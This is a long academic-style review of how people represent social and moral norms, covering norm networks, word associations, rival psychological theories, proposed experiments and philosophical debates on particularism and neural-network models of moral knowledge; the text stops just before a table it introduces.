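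Judging a concept differs from retrieving an instruction. Someone who answers "gross" to "cigarette" reveals an attitude to smoking, but not whether one may smoke on a restaurant's terrace. If people answer "food" and "candles" to "restaurant", the association model gives it a moral relevance of zero. That score is reasonable because few people consider restaurants a moral issue, but diners still have to wait to be seated and pay the bill. The same distinction applies to the test on rules of thumb. Ramezani and Xu counted about 72% of the rules as non-moral, so the model did well if it gave most everyday rules a low score.

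A word can score highly for moral relevance without telling anyone what to do, as the names of diseases show. Ramezani and colleagues trained a model to estimate association scores from historical texts, and found that it gave diseases such as cholera and malaria much higher moral relevance than randomly chosen words. They take this as a sign that the model works, because earlier research found that people moralise disease. The difference remained when diseases were compared with equally unpleasant words. However, Ramezani and Xu count "death" as a moral word, so a deadly disease could score highly just because people associate it with dying.

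Some methods capture more of what people know about moral actions than word associations do. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, told people about something a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do various other things. They used the ratings to build a hierarchy of moral violations, in which two actions are close together when people infer one from the other. That is a more definite relation than one word bringing another to mind.

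The type of cue might also matter. Malle and colleagues showed photographs, while the Small World of Words shows single words. A photograph of a restaurant contains particular tables and candles, which could distract people from more general thoughts. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) extended moral inference to images in *Visual moral inference and communication*, and the journal version, *Visual Moral Inference and Communication* (2026), reports that models using text alone fall short on this task, so words and pictures are not interchangeable as sources of moral information. But this explanation only works if the *word* "restaurant" brings more norms to mind than the picture does, and "waiter" and "menu" seem likelier answers to the word than "pay before you leave". Researchers could check by giving some people the word and others the picture, and asking both groups the same open question.

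### Associations as a record of moral talk

Another possibility is that associations reflect how people talk about moral matters rather than what causes their judgments. People may answer "bad" to "smoking" because they have often heard the two together. Associations that reflected only such talk would still do well on Ramezani and Xu's second test, because its target was the moral content of the news articles in which words appear.

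Several results suggest this. Swift (2020), in *Word Embeddings Inherently Recover the Conceptual Organization of the Human Mind*, used text from billions of web pages to recover most of the concepts found in English, Dutch and Japanese word-association networks. Ramezani and colleagues' historical model estimated moral relevance from text alone, and its estimates correlated at 0.67 with scores from people's associations. Xiang and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1, produce associations to the same 12,000 cues. Although Llama has no sensory experience, moral scores spread through its associations predicted the dictionary as well as scores spread through the human ones (0.29 against 0.28 overall).

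People's associations with the most negative words overall were more concrete than Llama's (42% of responses versus 36%). For example, people answered "vomit" with words like "smell" and "green". This concreteness did not help to predict the dictionary, but a dictionary made from news articles is a poor test of whether sensory experience helps. Ramezani and colleagues also argue that their scores capture more than proximity to moral words in text. For diseases and political leaders, they found no significant correlation between the scores and how often a word appears next to moral vocabulary. This rules out the simplest text-based explanation, that the scores only reflect words appearing together, but people can still pick up a moral association from whole conversations in which the two words are never side by side.

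To see how associations changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, Ramezani and Xu compared Spanish responses from before March 2020 with responses from December 2020 onwards. Pandemic words such as "protocol" gained more moral relevance than control words such as "rain", although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). The share of words that gained any moral associations was no higher for pandemic words (43 of 107) than for control words (64 of 150). The pandemic brought both new rules and new talk about rules, so either could explain the change.

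If word associations do mainly reflect what people talk about, the conflict with the restaurant study is much less surprising. People argue about smoking and abortion, and those arguments affect what they associate with the words. Hardly anyone argues about whether to sit on the chair or the table, so a norm that everybody follows may have almost no effect on word associations.

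## Rival explanations and the experiments that would separate them

Lists of norms, response times and word associations are compatible with a norm network, but people could know how to behave in a library without having one. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several other explanations of why judgment and behaviour vary with context. Some do not compete directly with the network hypothesis because they answer different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of normative cognition by whether the processes are fast or slow, how people represent norms, how much of the ability is innate and what motivates people to comply. The network hypothesis is mainly about how people represent norms.

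### Rules in a database

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich propose that people are born with two mechanisms for norms. The first detects norms in the community, infers their content and passes it to the second. The second stores the resulting rules in a database, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't.

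On this view, behaviour varies with context because the rules have conditions. An invented example is "if this is a library and nobody needs help, be quiet". In a stadium the first condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply. If a reader collapses in the library, the second condition fails, so shouting for help doesn't break the rule.

Sripada and Stich's evidence is mostly about motivation. In one experiment they describe, 240 people played an investment game in groups of four and could pay to reduce other players' earnings. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could gain from punishing a player who had contributed little. Even so, 84.3% punished someone at least once in six rounds. This is good evidence that people want to enforce norms as an end in itself, but they could have the same motivation if they stored norms as nodes in a network.

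Sripada and Stich leave the format of the database open. It might contain sentences or remembered examples, such as someone stealing from a church collection plate. If it contains examples, people would judge a new action by its similarity to them. If recent events and emotions prime only some of the examples, a person could judge the same case differently on different days. Sripada and Stich also suggest that people may rely on examples for quick judgments and on general rules when they have time to reflect, although they call this speculation.

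A norm network could therefore be the database. It competes only with the version of the theory in which people store each rule separately, like the index cards for different places.

### Categories formed for the occasion

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, treat judging an action as right or wrong as ordinary categorisation and reject the idea of a fixed set of moral rules. Few people think of toothbrushes and spare socks as belonging together until they have to pack for a trip, but frequent travellers become quick at forming the category. In the same way, someone who repeatedly classes lying as wrong becomes so practised that the judgment feels automatic.

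Context matters because people notice what is relevant to what they are doing. McHugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read a sentence about a basketball and then confirmed that basketballs float. They already knew this, but they confirmed it faster after a sentence that made floating relevant (someone had used the ball when a boat sank) than after one that didn't (the ball was well worn).

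In Aarts and Dijksterhuis's small experiment, a picture of a library sped up recognition of words about silence only among students who expected to go there. McHugh and colleagues expect goals to matter from the start, which would explain this result, whereas a spreading-activation model needs an addition to produce it.

Their theory also explains why people appear to follow principles. Someone who has often classed hitting and kicking as wrong may merge them into a broader category, "causing harm to people". An observer could describe her judgments with the rule "don't harm people", even though she did not use that rule to reach them.

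McHugh and colleagues apply the same idea to moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that a harmless taboo act is wrong but cannot say why. On this account, people get plenty of practice at calling such acts wrong but almost none at giving reasons, because they rarely discuss taboos. If so, people who have debated a taboo at length should be dumbfounded less often.

Almost anything about a situation or a person's past may affect the category that person forms. McHugh and colleagues count it as an advantage that the theory explains variable judgments without ad hoc additions, but this flexibility also makes it easy to fit the theory to results after the fact. To predict whether "be quiet" or "return books" will come to mind first for a library visitor, a researcher would have to measure the visitor's goals and past practice beforehand. The theory is also more about judging actions than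 choosing them, and a visitor who classes shouting as wrong still has to decide what to do.

### Learned values of actions

A third explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. Cushman (2013) distinguishes two ways of valuing an action. A person can value the action itself based on how it turned out in the past, or she can use her knowledge of causes to predict the outcome and value that. Ayars (2016) illustrates the difference with a dilemma in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people. The value of saving five lives conflicts with a strong aversion to pushing him.

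The first kind of learning, called model-free, can follow a simple rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a child has no opinion about talking loudly, so talking loudly starts with a value of 0 everywhere. Each time she talks loudly in a library, she gets a disapproving look, which counts as −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of talking loudly in a library falls to −0.20, then −0.36, then −0.49. When she talks loudly at a stadium, other fans join in, which counts as +1, and the value there rises to 0.49 after three visits. (The numbers are invented.) She now behaves differently in the two places, without any links between norms.

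Model-free learning produces a table with a number for each action in each context, which has the same form as Malle and colleagues' formula D(A, C). Even if all the numbers matched, they would represent what the community demands in Malle and colleagues' theory, but how things went for the learner in model-free learning.

A change in the rules would show the difference. Suppose the library puts up a sign saying that its ground floor is now for conversation. Someone who predicts outcomes can start talking at once. A purely model-free learner would still feel reluctant, and after three conversations with no bad reaction, her value for talking would have risen only from −0.49 to −0.25. Real visitors may well combine the two, talking because they have read the sign but still feeling uncomfortable.

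Ayars raises three problems for model-free learning as an explanation of moral judgment. People find many actions unpleasant without considering them wrong, so moral judgment must require something else. The theory predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments, but there is little evidence that they do. And it needs further assumptions, which lack support, to explain why intentions matter. People can also learn a norm from a single sentence, before they have experienced any consequences.

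Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use reinforcement learning to describe different explanations of why people comply with norms in the same terms, so that they can be compared. They are cautious about the evidence that people comply quickly and by habit. Some studies find that people are more generous or cooperative under time pressure, but this could reflect a general tendency to be kind rather than compliance with a norm. A better study would also vary whether a norm of cooperation is present, which Morris and Cushman say researchers have often not done. One experiment did try to instil a norm of competition, and time pressure still made people more cooperative. But the attempt changed contributions by only about one cent out of forty, so it was too weak to settle the matter.

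### Starting from behaviour

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that Sripada and Stich are wrong to define norms as rules. If mental rules are sentences in the head, the definition assumes an answer to the question researchers are investigating. If they aren't, it is unclear what distinguishes them from other thoughts. She proposes that psychologists should instead explain three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing, and commenting on what people should do.

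In Heyes's theory, children begin with general learning abilities that humans share with other animals, and later learn from the people around them to reason explicitly about norms. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) summarise the first stage as keeping track of how often people do things and what happens next, without representing norms, expectations or intentions. A toddler who is quiet in the library could thus be responding to past reactions, while the child's mother follows a rule she can state. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy themselves prefer a middle position between Heyes's theory and theories that treat norm psychology as innate.

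Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, share Heyes's doubts about mental rules but ask how one could define compliance without mentioning a rule. Heyes replied in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), which she wrote before her original article appeared in print. She defines compliance as any behaviour that other members of the group maintain by reacting to it, and enforcement as behaviour that maintains compliance in others through reward and punishment.

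Heyes defines each term by the other, but a researcher could still identify both at once by finding reactions that keep a behaviour going. The larger problem is that the definition seems too broad. Friends who laugh at someone's jokes encourage him to tell more, but they need not think he ought to. If joking counts as compliance, the definition doesn't distinguish norms from habits that people happen to enjoy. Adding that the group *demands* the behaviour would exclude the jokes, but then Heyes would need to explain what a demand is without reintroducing rules.

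Westra and Andrews start from "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains through social pressure. They expect these patterns to come from a mixture of psychological mechanisms that varies between norms and between people. One person might keep quiet in a library because she knows the rule, another from habit and a third because everyone else is quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also allow that some norms may not be represented in anyone's mind.

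This pluralism is plausible, given how different the norms against littering, belching and murder are. However, a pluralist can explain almost any experimental result by assigning it to a different mechanism. Pluralism is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which norms work through which mechanism.

### When may someone jump the queue?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, studied the norm against jumping a queue, which nearly everyone knows and people often make exceptions to. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In each scenario, someone wanted to go ahead without waiting. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his spoon, another wanted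 to buy a second soda, and a third had diabetes and urgently needed sugar.

People judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable (yes or no). They also rated how it would affect the person doing it, others in the queue, and people in general if everyone in that situation did the same. The scale ran from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off).

The proportion of people who accepted queue-jumping varied gradually across scenarios, whereas the rule "don't cut" would have produced low acceptance in all of them. Awad and colleagues also considered the rule that people may cut only if they don't want the main service (at a deli, buying something), but it did not explain the variation either. Acceptance correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone doing the same.

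Awad and colleagues take the gradual pattern as a hint that people don't use a simple rule. But each person answered only yes or no, so the pattern describes the group. If 60% of people have a rule with an exception for dropped spoons and 40% have a rule without one, acceptance will be 60% even though everyone applies a simple rule. Awad and colleagues also think people may differ over what a queue's main service is, which would likewise produce a gradual pattern across the group.

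The correlation doesn't show that people reached their judgments by imagining everyone doing the same. Someone who already thinks the man should get his spoon may rate the general practice as harmless for that reason. Awad and colleagues asked half the participants for ratings first and half for judgments first, and the order made no significant difference in any scenario. They suggest that people considered the consequences in both orders. But order would also make no difference if people ignored the consequences when they judged. With roughly 50 people per order in each scenario, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points.

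### Could activation explain the exceptions?

Activation can explain some of the exceptions. The word "diabetic" might activate a norm of helping people in need, which most people consider more important than waiting one's turn. Many customers have seen someone ask for a clean spoon, so the deli could activate that exception as a separate norm.

Tap water and soda are harder. Awad and colleagues point out that a customer can usually ask for a glass of water without queuing again but probably not for a soda, even if both requests take equally long. The place, the people and the rule about queuing are the same, and both drinks are closely associated with a deli. A norm network could contain a separate norm for each drink, but then experience with those drinks would do the explaining. (Imagining everyone doing the same does not obviously separate them either, because plenty of customers want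 water. The fact that soda is for sale may matter more.)

Unfamiliar cases are harder for semantic-network models to explain. Few people will have seen an oven-repair technician go to the front of a queue to question the cashier, but people can still judge whether he is allowed to. Activation could bring the relevant considerations to mind, such as that he is working and that customers need the oven. But people also have to combine these considerations, and a model that only passes activation between norms doesn't describe how they do so.

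The study therefore counts against activation as a complete theory of moral judgment, though Malle and colleagues do not claim it is one. It is less relevant to whether people know the ordinary rule through activation. Awad and colleagues did not report response times, so their results can't show which exceptions people recognise at once and which they have to work out.

### Who does what to whom

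Combining considerations also requires knowing how they fit together, which ordinary links do not record. Malle and colleagues' warning about tables and chairs is an example. In a restaurant, the nodes "table", "chair", "eat" and "sit" all become active together, so each is linked to the other three. The network would be the same in a society where people sat on tables and ate off chairs.

Link strengths help a little. If people mention eating more often with tables than with chairs, the link between "eat" and "table" will be stronger. But link strengths aren't enough when the same items can combine in more than one way. For example, a librarian may tell a reader to leave, and a reader may tell a librarian that a book is missing. Both norms link "librarian", "reader" and "tell", and no choice of strengths can show who tells whom what. Arrows don't help once the network contains both norms,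 because they will run in both directions. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each person or thing to its role.

Prohibitions pose a similar problem. "Run" might be linked to "jogging path" because people should run there and to "library" because they must not. A plain link would bring running to mind in both places without indicating whether to do it.

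Malle and colleagues' norm network mostly avoids the objection because its nodes are whole instructions. "Sit on the chair" is one node and "eat at the table" is another, so the network can't mix them up. But since all the structure is inside the nodes, the links between norms don't explain how a person understands the instructions. The objection applies more directly to networks of single words, like those that Ramezani and Xu built from word associations.

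A modeller can add the structure by giving each norm its own node and labelling the links from it. In this example, each row is a label and each entry is the concept the link leads to.

| Label | Norm 1 | Norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | library | library |
| Type | permission | permission |
| Who acts | librarian | reader |
| Action | tell | tell |
| To whom | reader | librarian |
| Message | "please leave" | "a book is missing" |

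The two norms are now distinct, although they share most of their concepts. Awad and colleagues add structure in another way, by modeling queue judgments as a graph in which a link from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. In their example, John never lets anyone cut at the airport, but elsewhere he lets people cut if he is on time. A table attached to his preference gives his answer for each combination of place and punctuality, without using link strengths.

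The resulting network, with its labelled links, is still a semantic network in the older sense, since Quillian's model already distinguished between what a robin is and what it has. But it goes beyond a model made only of associations of varying strength. Spreading activation can still find norm 1, but another process has to read the labels and work out that the librarian is the one who may speak.

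The labelled version is also very close to a database of rules, since each column of the table could be written as a sentence with conditions without losing any information. The remaining difference is that norms in the network hypothesis have links to *each other*, so experiments need to look for those links.

### Two ways to produce the same list

When people list norms, they may go from one norm to the next along a link in a semantic network, so their lists could be evidence of that network. But a disagreement about lists of animals shows how hard it is to infer a network from a list.

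When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to name them in groups. Someone might start with pets, pause, and continue with African animals. In 2012 Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd compared this to an animal leaving a bush when the berries become scarce. Their model places words with similar meanings close together in a space, with no links between words. In the model, people search near the last animal they named and switch to a more general search of memory when they find too few new ones.

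Joshua Abbott, Thomas Griffiths and Joseph Austerweil, who also co-authored the norm-network theory, showed that a simpler process produces much the same pattern. They simulated a random walk, which moves from node to node by following links at random, on a network built from word associations. The simulation included no decision to switch between groups of animals, but it still produced such groups, with longer pauses between them.

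A small example with norms shows why. Suppose "be quiet", "whisper" and "silence your phone" are closely linked. From any of them, the walk has a 45% chance of moving to each of the other two and a 10% chance of moving to "return books". The walk starts at "be quiet", and each step takes the same time. A person reports a norm only when the walk first reaches it.

| Norms about noise already listed | Average steps to the next new norm |
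|---|---|
| one | 1 |
| two | 1.8 |
| all three | 10 |

After two norms about noise, each step has a 55% chance of reaching a new norm, so it takes 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 steps on average. After all three, the only new norm left is "return books", which takes an average of 1 / 0.10 = 10 steps to reach. The list therefore has a long pause before the change of subject, as if the person had run out of norms about noise and decided to think about books.

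Jones, Hills and Todd replied that the random walk could be simple only because its network was complex. Researchers had built the network from people's responses to cue words, and people have to search memory to produce those responses. The network might therefore already contain the results of a guided search. More generally, a simple search through a complicated structure can produce the same list as a complicated search through a simple structure, so researchers can't identify both the search and the structure from the list alone.

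The problem is worse for norms because people list so few of them. Malle and colleagues report that people listed about six norms per scene and typed two-thirds of them in the first 30 seconds. Such short lists can contain few groups, so they would provide little evidence to separate the theories even if the theories predicted different pauses. The weak tendency to list widely shared norms first is consistent with both a random walk and a guided search.

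### Four tests

Heyes complains that researchers often confirm a prediction of their own theory without asking whether a rival predicts the same thing. She recommends looking for conditions in which one theory predicts an effect and another predicts none. The table applies her approach to the norm network and three of its rivals. "Separate rules" means rules with no links between them, which is only one version of Sripada and Stich's database. All four tests are proposals, although existing data could help with the first two.

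| Test | Norm network | Separate rules | Categories formed for a goal | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one norm prime another? | Yes, if they are strongly linked | No | Yes, if both serve the current goal | No |
| Do norm lists have more clusters than shuffled lists? | Yes, and the clusters are stable | No | Yes, but they change with the goal | No |
| Does library furniture on a beach activate "be quiet"? | Context-first: no. Feature-first: yes | Only if the rule mentions furniture | Only if it matters to what the person is doing | Partly, if the scene resembles a library |
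| Do serious norms work like etiquette? | Yes, if their links are equally strong | Yes, if they are equally familiar | Yes, if people have practised them equally | Serious norms are harder to unlearn |

A priming experiment could test whether one norm activates another. People would judge one library norm, then see a library and judge whether "take calls outside" applies there. The first norm would be one that people either often or rarely list together with "take calls outside". Norms of both kinds should be equally familiar and equally related in wording to "take calls outside", which researchers could check with word-association data. Otherwise the experiment might only repeat the finding that people recognize "doctor" more quickly after seeing "nurse".

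The picture of the library should stay on the screen. Otherwise, "return books" could make people think of a library, which could then bring "take calls outside" to mind even if the two norms aren't linked. If the library is already in view and its norms are simply listed together, as on an index card, there is no reason for one earlier norm to help more than the other.

The retracted paper by Lindenberg, Joly and Stapel cannot count as a test of this, but Malle and colleagues' recognition experiment might allow a rough first test. Each scene had 14 actions in random order, seven of them local, so one local action should have directly followed another about three times per scene. For the 322 people in the analysis, that makes nearly 3,900 such pairs of trials, or about 1,300 for each type of norm. There are only about four pairs of trials for each pair of norms, but a researcher could compare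 all the strongly linked pairs with all the weakly linked ones.

**Networks from lists.** In the second test, researchers would link two norms if people list them close together more often than the norms' popularity predicts. They would then compare the network's clustering with that of networks built from shuffled lists for the same scene, keeping each norm's popularity and each list's length. A completely random network would be too easy a comparison, because a memory like the box of index cards would pass that test too.

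Malle and colleagues collected suitable lists but did not report this analysis in 2021. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because a guided search also produces clusters. Varying people's goals would help separate the two explanations. If some participants imagine going to the library to study and others to meet a friend, a fixed network should give both groups similar clusters, while under McHugh and colleagues' theory we would expect the clusters to differ.

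The same people should also make lists on several occasions, because a network estimated from many people's lists may not exist in any one person. Heyes warns more generally against explaining a feature of a group by assuming that each member has that feature in their head. Her example is group size, which depends on much more than members' beliefs about it.

Malle and colleagues ask whether bookshelves alone can activate the norm of being quiet. Their experiments can't show this, because each picture was of an ordinary scene whose features matched the place. A beach with bookshelves and reading desks would separate the two. If "be quiet" comes to mind more readily there than on an ordinary beach, the furniture probably activated it. Researchers should also show a library with sand and deckchairs, in case people simply respond more slowly to odd pictures.

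Afterwards, participants should say what kind of place they saw. Context-first activation could also bring "be quiet" to mind for someone who took the scene for an open-air library, so the clearest evidence would come from people who took it for a beach. The result would still show only how norms become active, not whether they are linked to each other.

**Serious norms and etiquette.** The final experiment would test whether results from libraries and restaurants apply to more serious norms. Medical settings have serious norms that depend on context. In an examination room, a doctor must get a patient's consent before touching her, as well as knock before coming in. Experimenters could compare how quickly doctors recognise norms of each kind, choosing norms that come up equally often and take equally long to read.

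The network theory predicts that a norm's seriousness affects speed only through the strength of the links. The theory of learned values makes a clearer prediction about changed circumstances, which is that people who have met stronger disapproval for one action than another should remain more reluctant to do it after both have become harmless. Westra and Andrews expect different norms to depend on different mechanisms, so different results for consent and knocking would fit their view. However, it would be hard for a pluralist to predict the difference before seeing the data.

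## What a network picture implies for moral philosophy

An experiment could show how quickly doctors recognise that they need a patient's consent, but not that they do need it. Philosophers have used network models to describe what moral knowledge is and to ask whether it consists of principles. The models also raise the question of how far people should trust the norms that come to mind.

### Moral knowledge as a skill

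In the 1990s, the philosophers Paul Churchland, Owen Flanagan and Andy Clark discussed an account of moral knowledge called moral network theory. It starts from distributed networks, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units. In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, Churchland (1998) explains the idea with an artificial network that learned to recognise faces from photographs. Each pattern of activity over the network's middle layer is a point in an abstract space with one dimension for each unit in that layer. Training adjusts the connections until faces fall in one region of the space and other objects in another, with a particular spot for each person the network has learned to recognise.

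Churchland suggests that moral learning divides up a space in the brain in the same way, with regions for actions such as lying, cheating and betraying. Each region has a prototype at its centre, and people see a new case as an instance of the nearest prototype.

Suppose a woman hears someone make a trivial but hurtful remark about her friend and says nothing to the friend about it. In this invented example, the space has only two dimensions, how much the friend would want to know and how much the truth would hurt her. (The units in a real network rarely have such tidy meanings.)

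| Point in the space | Want to know | Hurt | Distance to "being tactful" | Distance to "deceiving a friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: being tactful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Prototype: deceiving a friend | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Her silence, at first | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Her silence, after a new fact | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Suppose a woman hears an unkind remark about her friend and doesn't mention it to the friend. Her silence seems tactful until someone points out that the friend is about to ask the person who made the remark for a job reference. The friend would now very much want to know, and the same silence looks like deceit. Churchland thinks much moral argument works like this. People draw attention to aspects of a case until it looks more like one prototype and less like another, and they rarely deduce conclusions from premises they share. In the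 abortion debate, for example, one side compares an embryo to a clump of cells and the other compares it to a tiny person.

In Malle and colleagues' network, "don't deceive a friend" would be a node containing an instruction, whereas Churchland's network has no such node and stores all its prototypes in the same connections. Distance in the network's activation space plays the role that links play in a norm network. But Churchland also expects context and priming to affect moral perception, so most of the experiments on activation can't distinguish the two kinds of network.

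### Can people manage without rules?

Churchland argues in *Rules* (2015) that moral skill cannot depend on following rules. Chimpanzees have no language to state rules in, yet an adult will scold a youngster that steals food from an infant. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost all language after a stroke but still comforted upset children and shared out pastries fairly. And a basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could never find the relevant one in time.

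These examples are evidence against the view that people consult rules stored as sentences. They are weaker evidence against Sripada and Stich's database, whose rules might be stored in some other format. Aunt Betty had also had decades to learn about fairness before her stroke. Checking 10,000 rules one by one would be hopelessly slow, but spreading activation can find the right rule without checking the others. A norm network could therefore be as fast as Churchland requires.

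Clark accepted much of this picture but gave language a larger role, because people have to solve moral problems together. Experienced drivers seldom think about the rules of the road, but two drivers who have just collided need to say who had right of way. Churchland could answer that stating a rule is one more way of changing how another person sees a case. That gives rules a place in moral life, but it also means that Aunt Betty, who could still divide the pastries fairly, had lost something by being unable to explain to a disappointed child why the shares were fair.

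Prototypes may not be enough for classifying actions either. A surgeon's incision looks much like a stabbing. To tell them apart, people need to know what surgery is for and that the patient agreed to it. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* argues that people sometimes draw on theoretical knowledge of this kind when they classify actions morally. Churchland could add dimensions for purpose and consent, but the network would then have to represent who consented to what, which is the binding problem again.

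People could also manage without rules or prototypes if they store examples, a possibility Sripada and Stich allow. According to White (2013), in *Models of Moral Cognition*, Stich suggested in a 1989 talk that storing examples would explain why moral teachers tend to prefer parables to definitions.

Churchland supports his theory with evidence from brain damage, including the case of a patient known as EVR, a respected accountant who had a tumour removed from the front of his brain. EVR's IQ was still 140 afterwards, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility, and his marriage also ended. The case shows that intelligence is not enough for living well with other people, but it doesn't show that EVR had lost his moral prototypes. By Churchland's own account, the surgery cut EVR's practical reasoning off from the emotional reactions that normally accompany it. He may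 have recognised situations as well as ever but failed to act on what he saw.

### Do reasons change with context?

If people judge cases by their similarity to prototypes, perhaps there are no moral principles to discover. Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles, and moral generalists think it does. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues mainly from holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines holism as the claim that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count the other way. That a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it might be a reason not to. In an example from *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism*, someone promises to pick up a friend, but the reason to keep the promise disappears when they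 learn that the friend is plotting a terrorist attack.

The research on activation doesn't favor holism over rules with conditions, like those in Sripada and Stich's database. Both explain equally well why "be quiet" comes to mind in a library but not in a stadium. A generalist can even derive quiet libraries and noisy stadiums from a single principle, such as not disturbing people who are trying to concentrate. The principle holds in the stadium too, but it permits noise there because nobody is trying to concentrate.

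Exceptions don't settle the matter either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers the reply that the true principle is "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the right verdict, the features of the case, not the principle, make the killing permissible. Both sides would then expect people to make the same judgments, so no experiment on judgments could decide between them. A survey of actual norms could not refute holism either, because holism is a claim about what is *possible* and allows that some reasons do in fact count the same way every time.

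Psychology has more to offer on the practical question of whether principles are useful guides. If the exceptions to "don't jump the queue" were endless, nobody could learn them all. Awad and colleagues' study suggests that there are many exceptions, but it doesn't show that they are endless.

### Guarini's networks

Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that neural networks might show how, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini built some to test the idea.

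*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes Guarini's first experiment, from 2006. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases involving two people, Jack and Jill. For example, a case in which Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives was labelled permissible, and one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money was labelled impermissible. The network then classified 38 further cases relatively well, although Wallach gives no figure for its accuracy. It could become biased towards one sex if the training cases didn't treat Jack and Jill alike, and it could not state a principle or give a reason for any of its verdicts. Guarini concluded that particularism may contain some insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle.

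In 2013 Guarini described a larger network, trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. In each case, one person either kills another or allows the other to die. The cases also involve six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as freedom from an imposed burden. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a working memory. Guarini trained it to give a verdict on the case so far after each phrase, because networks learned faster that way than when they gave one only at the end.

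Guarini interprets the results by distinguishing total standards from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an action, but something else may outweigh it. He uses a weak version of the contributory standard, in which killing can count more heavily against some actions than others but never counts in favor of one.

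The most informative cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which a person wakes up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use the person's kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The network classified all 37 cases of killing to escape the burden as impermissible, including 33 test cases. But when he examined its internal pattern for one of them, the pattern was closer to those for permissible cases than to those for impermissible ones.

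Guarini's explanation is that killing and freedom from a burden make separate contributions, whose sizes change between the internal layer and the output. To illustrate with invented numbers, killing might contribute −0.4 and freedom +0.6 internally, for a total of +0.2, but −0.8 and +0.5 at the output, for a total of −0.3. He also tested the parts separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" alone as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless placeholder and added freedom from a burden, the network classified the result as permissible.

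This is good evidence against treating "killing to escape a burden" as indivisible within the network. It is weaker evidence against Dancy, who holds a more moderate holism. A reason can make its own contribution in one case and still count the other way in some case that Guarini never included. The training method may also have affected the result, because requiring verdicts on unfinished cases makes a network more likely to give each phrase its own effect. Guarini also supplied the labels, so if his judgments followed contributory standards, a network that learned to copy them would probably behave as though it had those standards too.

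The experiments weaken Dancy's appeal to neural networks. A network that was never given a principle can still behave as if it had learned some, so learning from examples alone doesn't show that principles are absent. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds that people need *surveyable* standards, which are short and simple enough to use. On this view, such standards are attempts to describe how cases resemble each other, and it is doubtful that Dancy's particularism can explain why some cases resemble each other more than others do.

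### Assessing the shape of a moral outlook

A network can also represent what one person believes. Peter Levine, in *morality as a network (revisited)*, treats each of a person's moral ideas as a node. Some are general principles, some are feelings about particular things (his example is his fondness for Tufts University, his employer), and some are ideals that people only half believe, such as Hollywood's idea of love. One idea may entail another, resemble it or be in "fruitful tension" with it. A person could describe and defend these links, whereas a link between two norms in Malle and colleagues' theory represents only how often the norms are active together.

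Levine thinks philosophers have been too quick to assume that a moral outlook should look like a tree, with the most general principles at the root. Suppose someone has five moral beliefs, and the only links are between "maximise happiness" and each of the other four. If she comes to doubt that principle, the other four beliefs lose all their connections. If the five beliefs formed a ring instead, she could give up any one of them and the rest would still be connected.

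Levine would therefore ask how extensive and dense a person's network is, whether its most connected ideas are correct and weighty, and whether the person has faced up to its conflicts. He admires people who are aware of tensions in their outlook more than people who have simplified their principles to remove those tensions. Elsewhere he writes that rich, connected and not overly centralised networks are probably best for discussion with other people.

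A racist's outlook can be rich and connected, with beliefs about history, family and religion that all support one another. Levine does not approve of such an outlook, because he also asks whether its central ideas are intuitively correct, and he thinks some beliefs make a person worse whatever else that person believes. His verdict then depends largely on intuitions about single beliefs. The structure of a network can show that someone has ignored a conflict or relies too heavily on one principle, but not whether that principle is true.

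### Why two people reach different verdicts

In *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik uses a simpler network to explain moral disagreement. He gives each concept a valence, meaning how good or bad it seems to a person. He then multiplies each valence by the strength of the concept's link to the issue and adds the results to get the person's verdict. The table shows two people's views of abortion. The values for murder follow Tomasik's example, and the others are invented.

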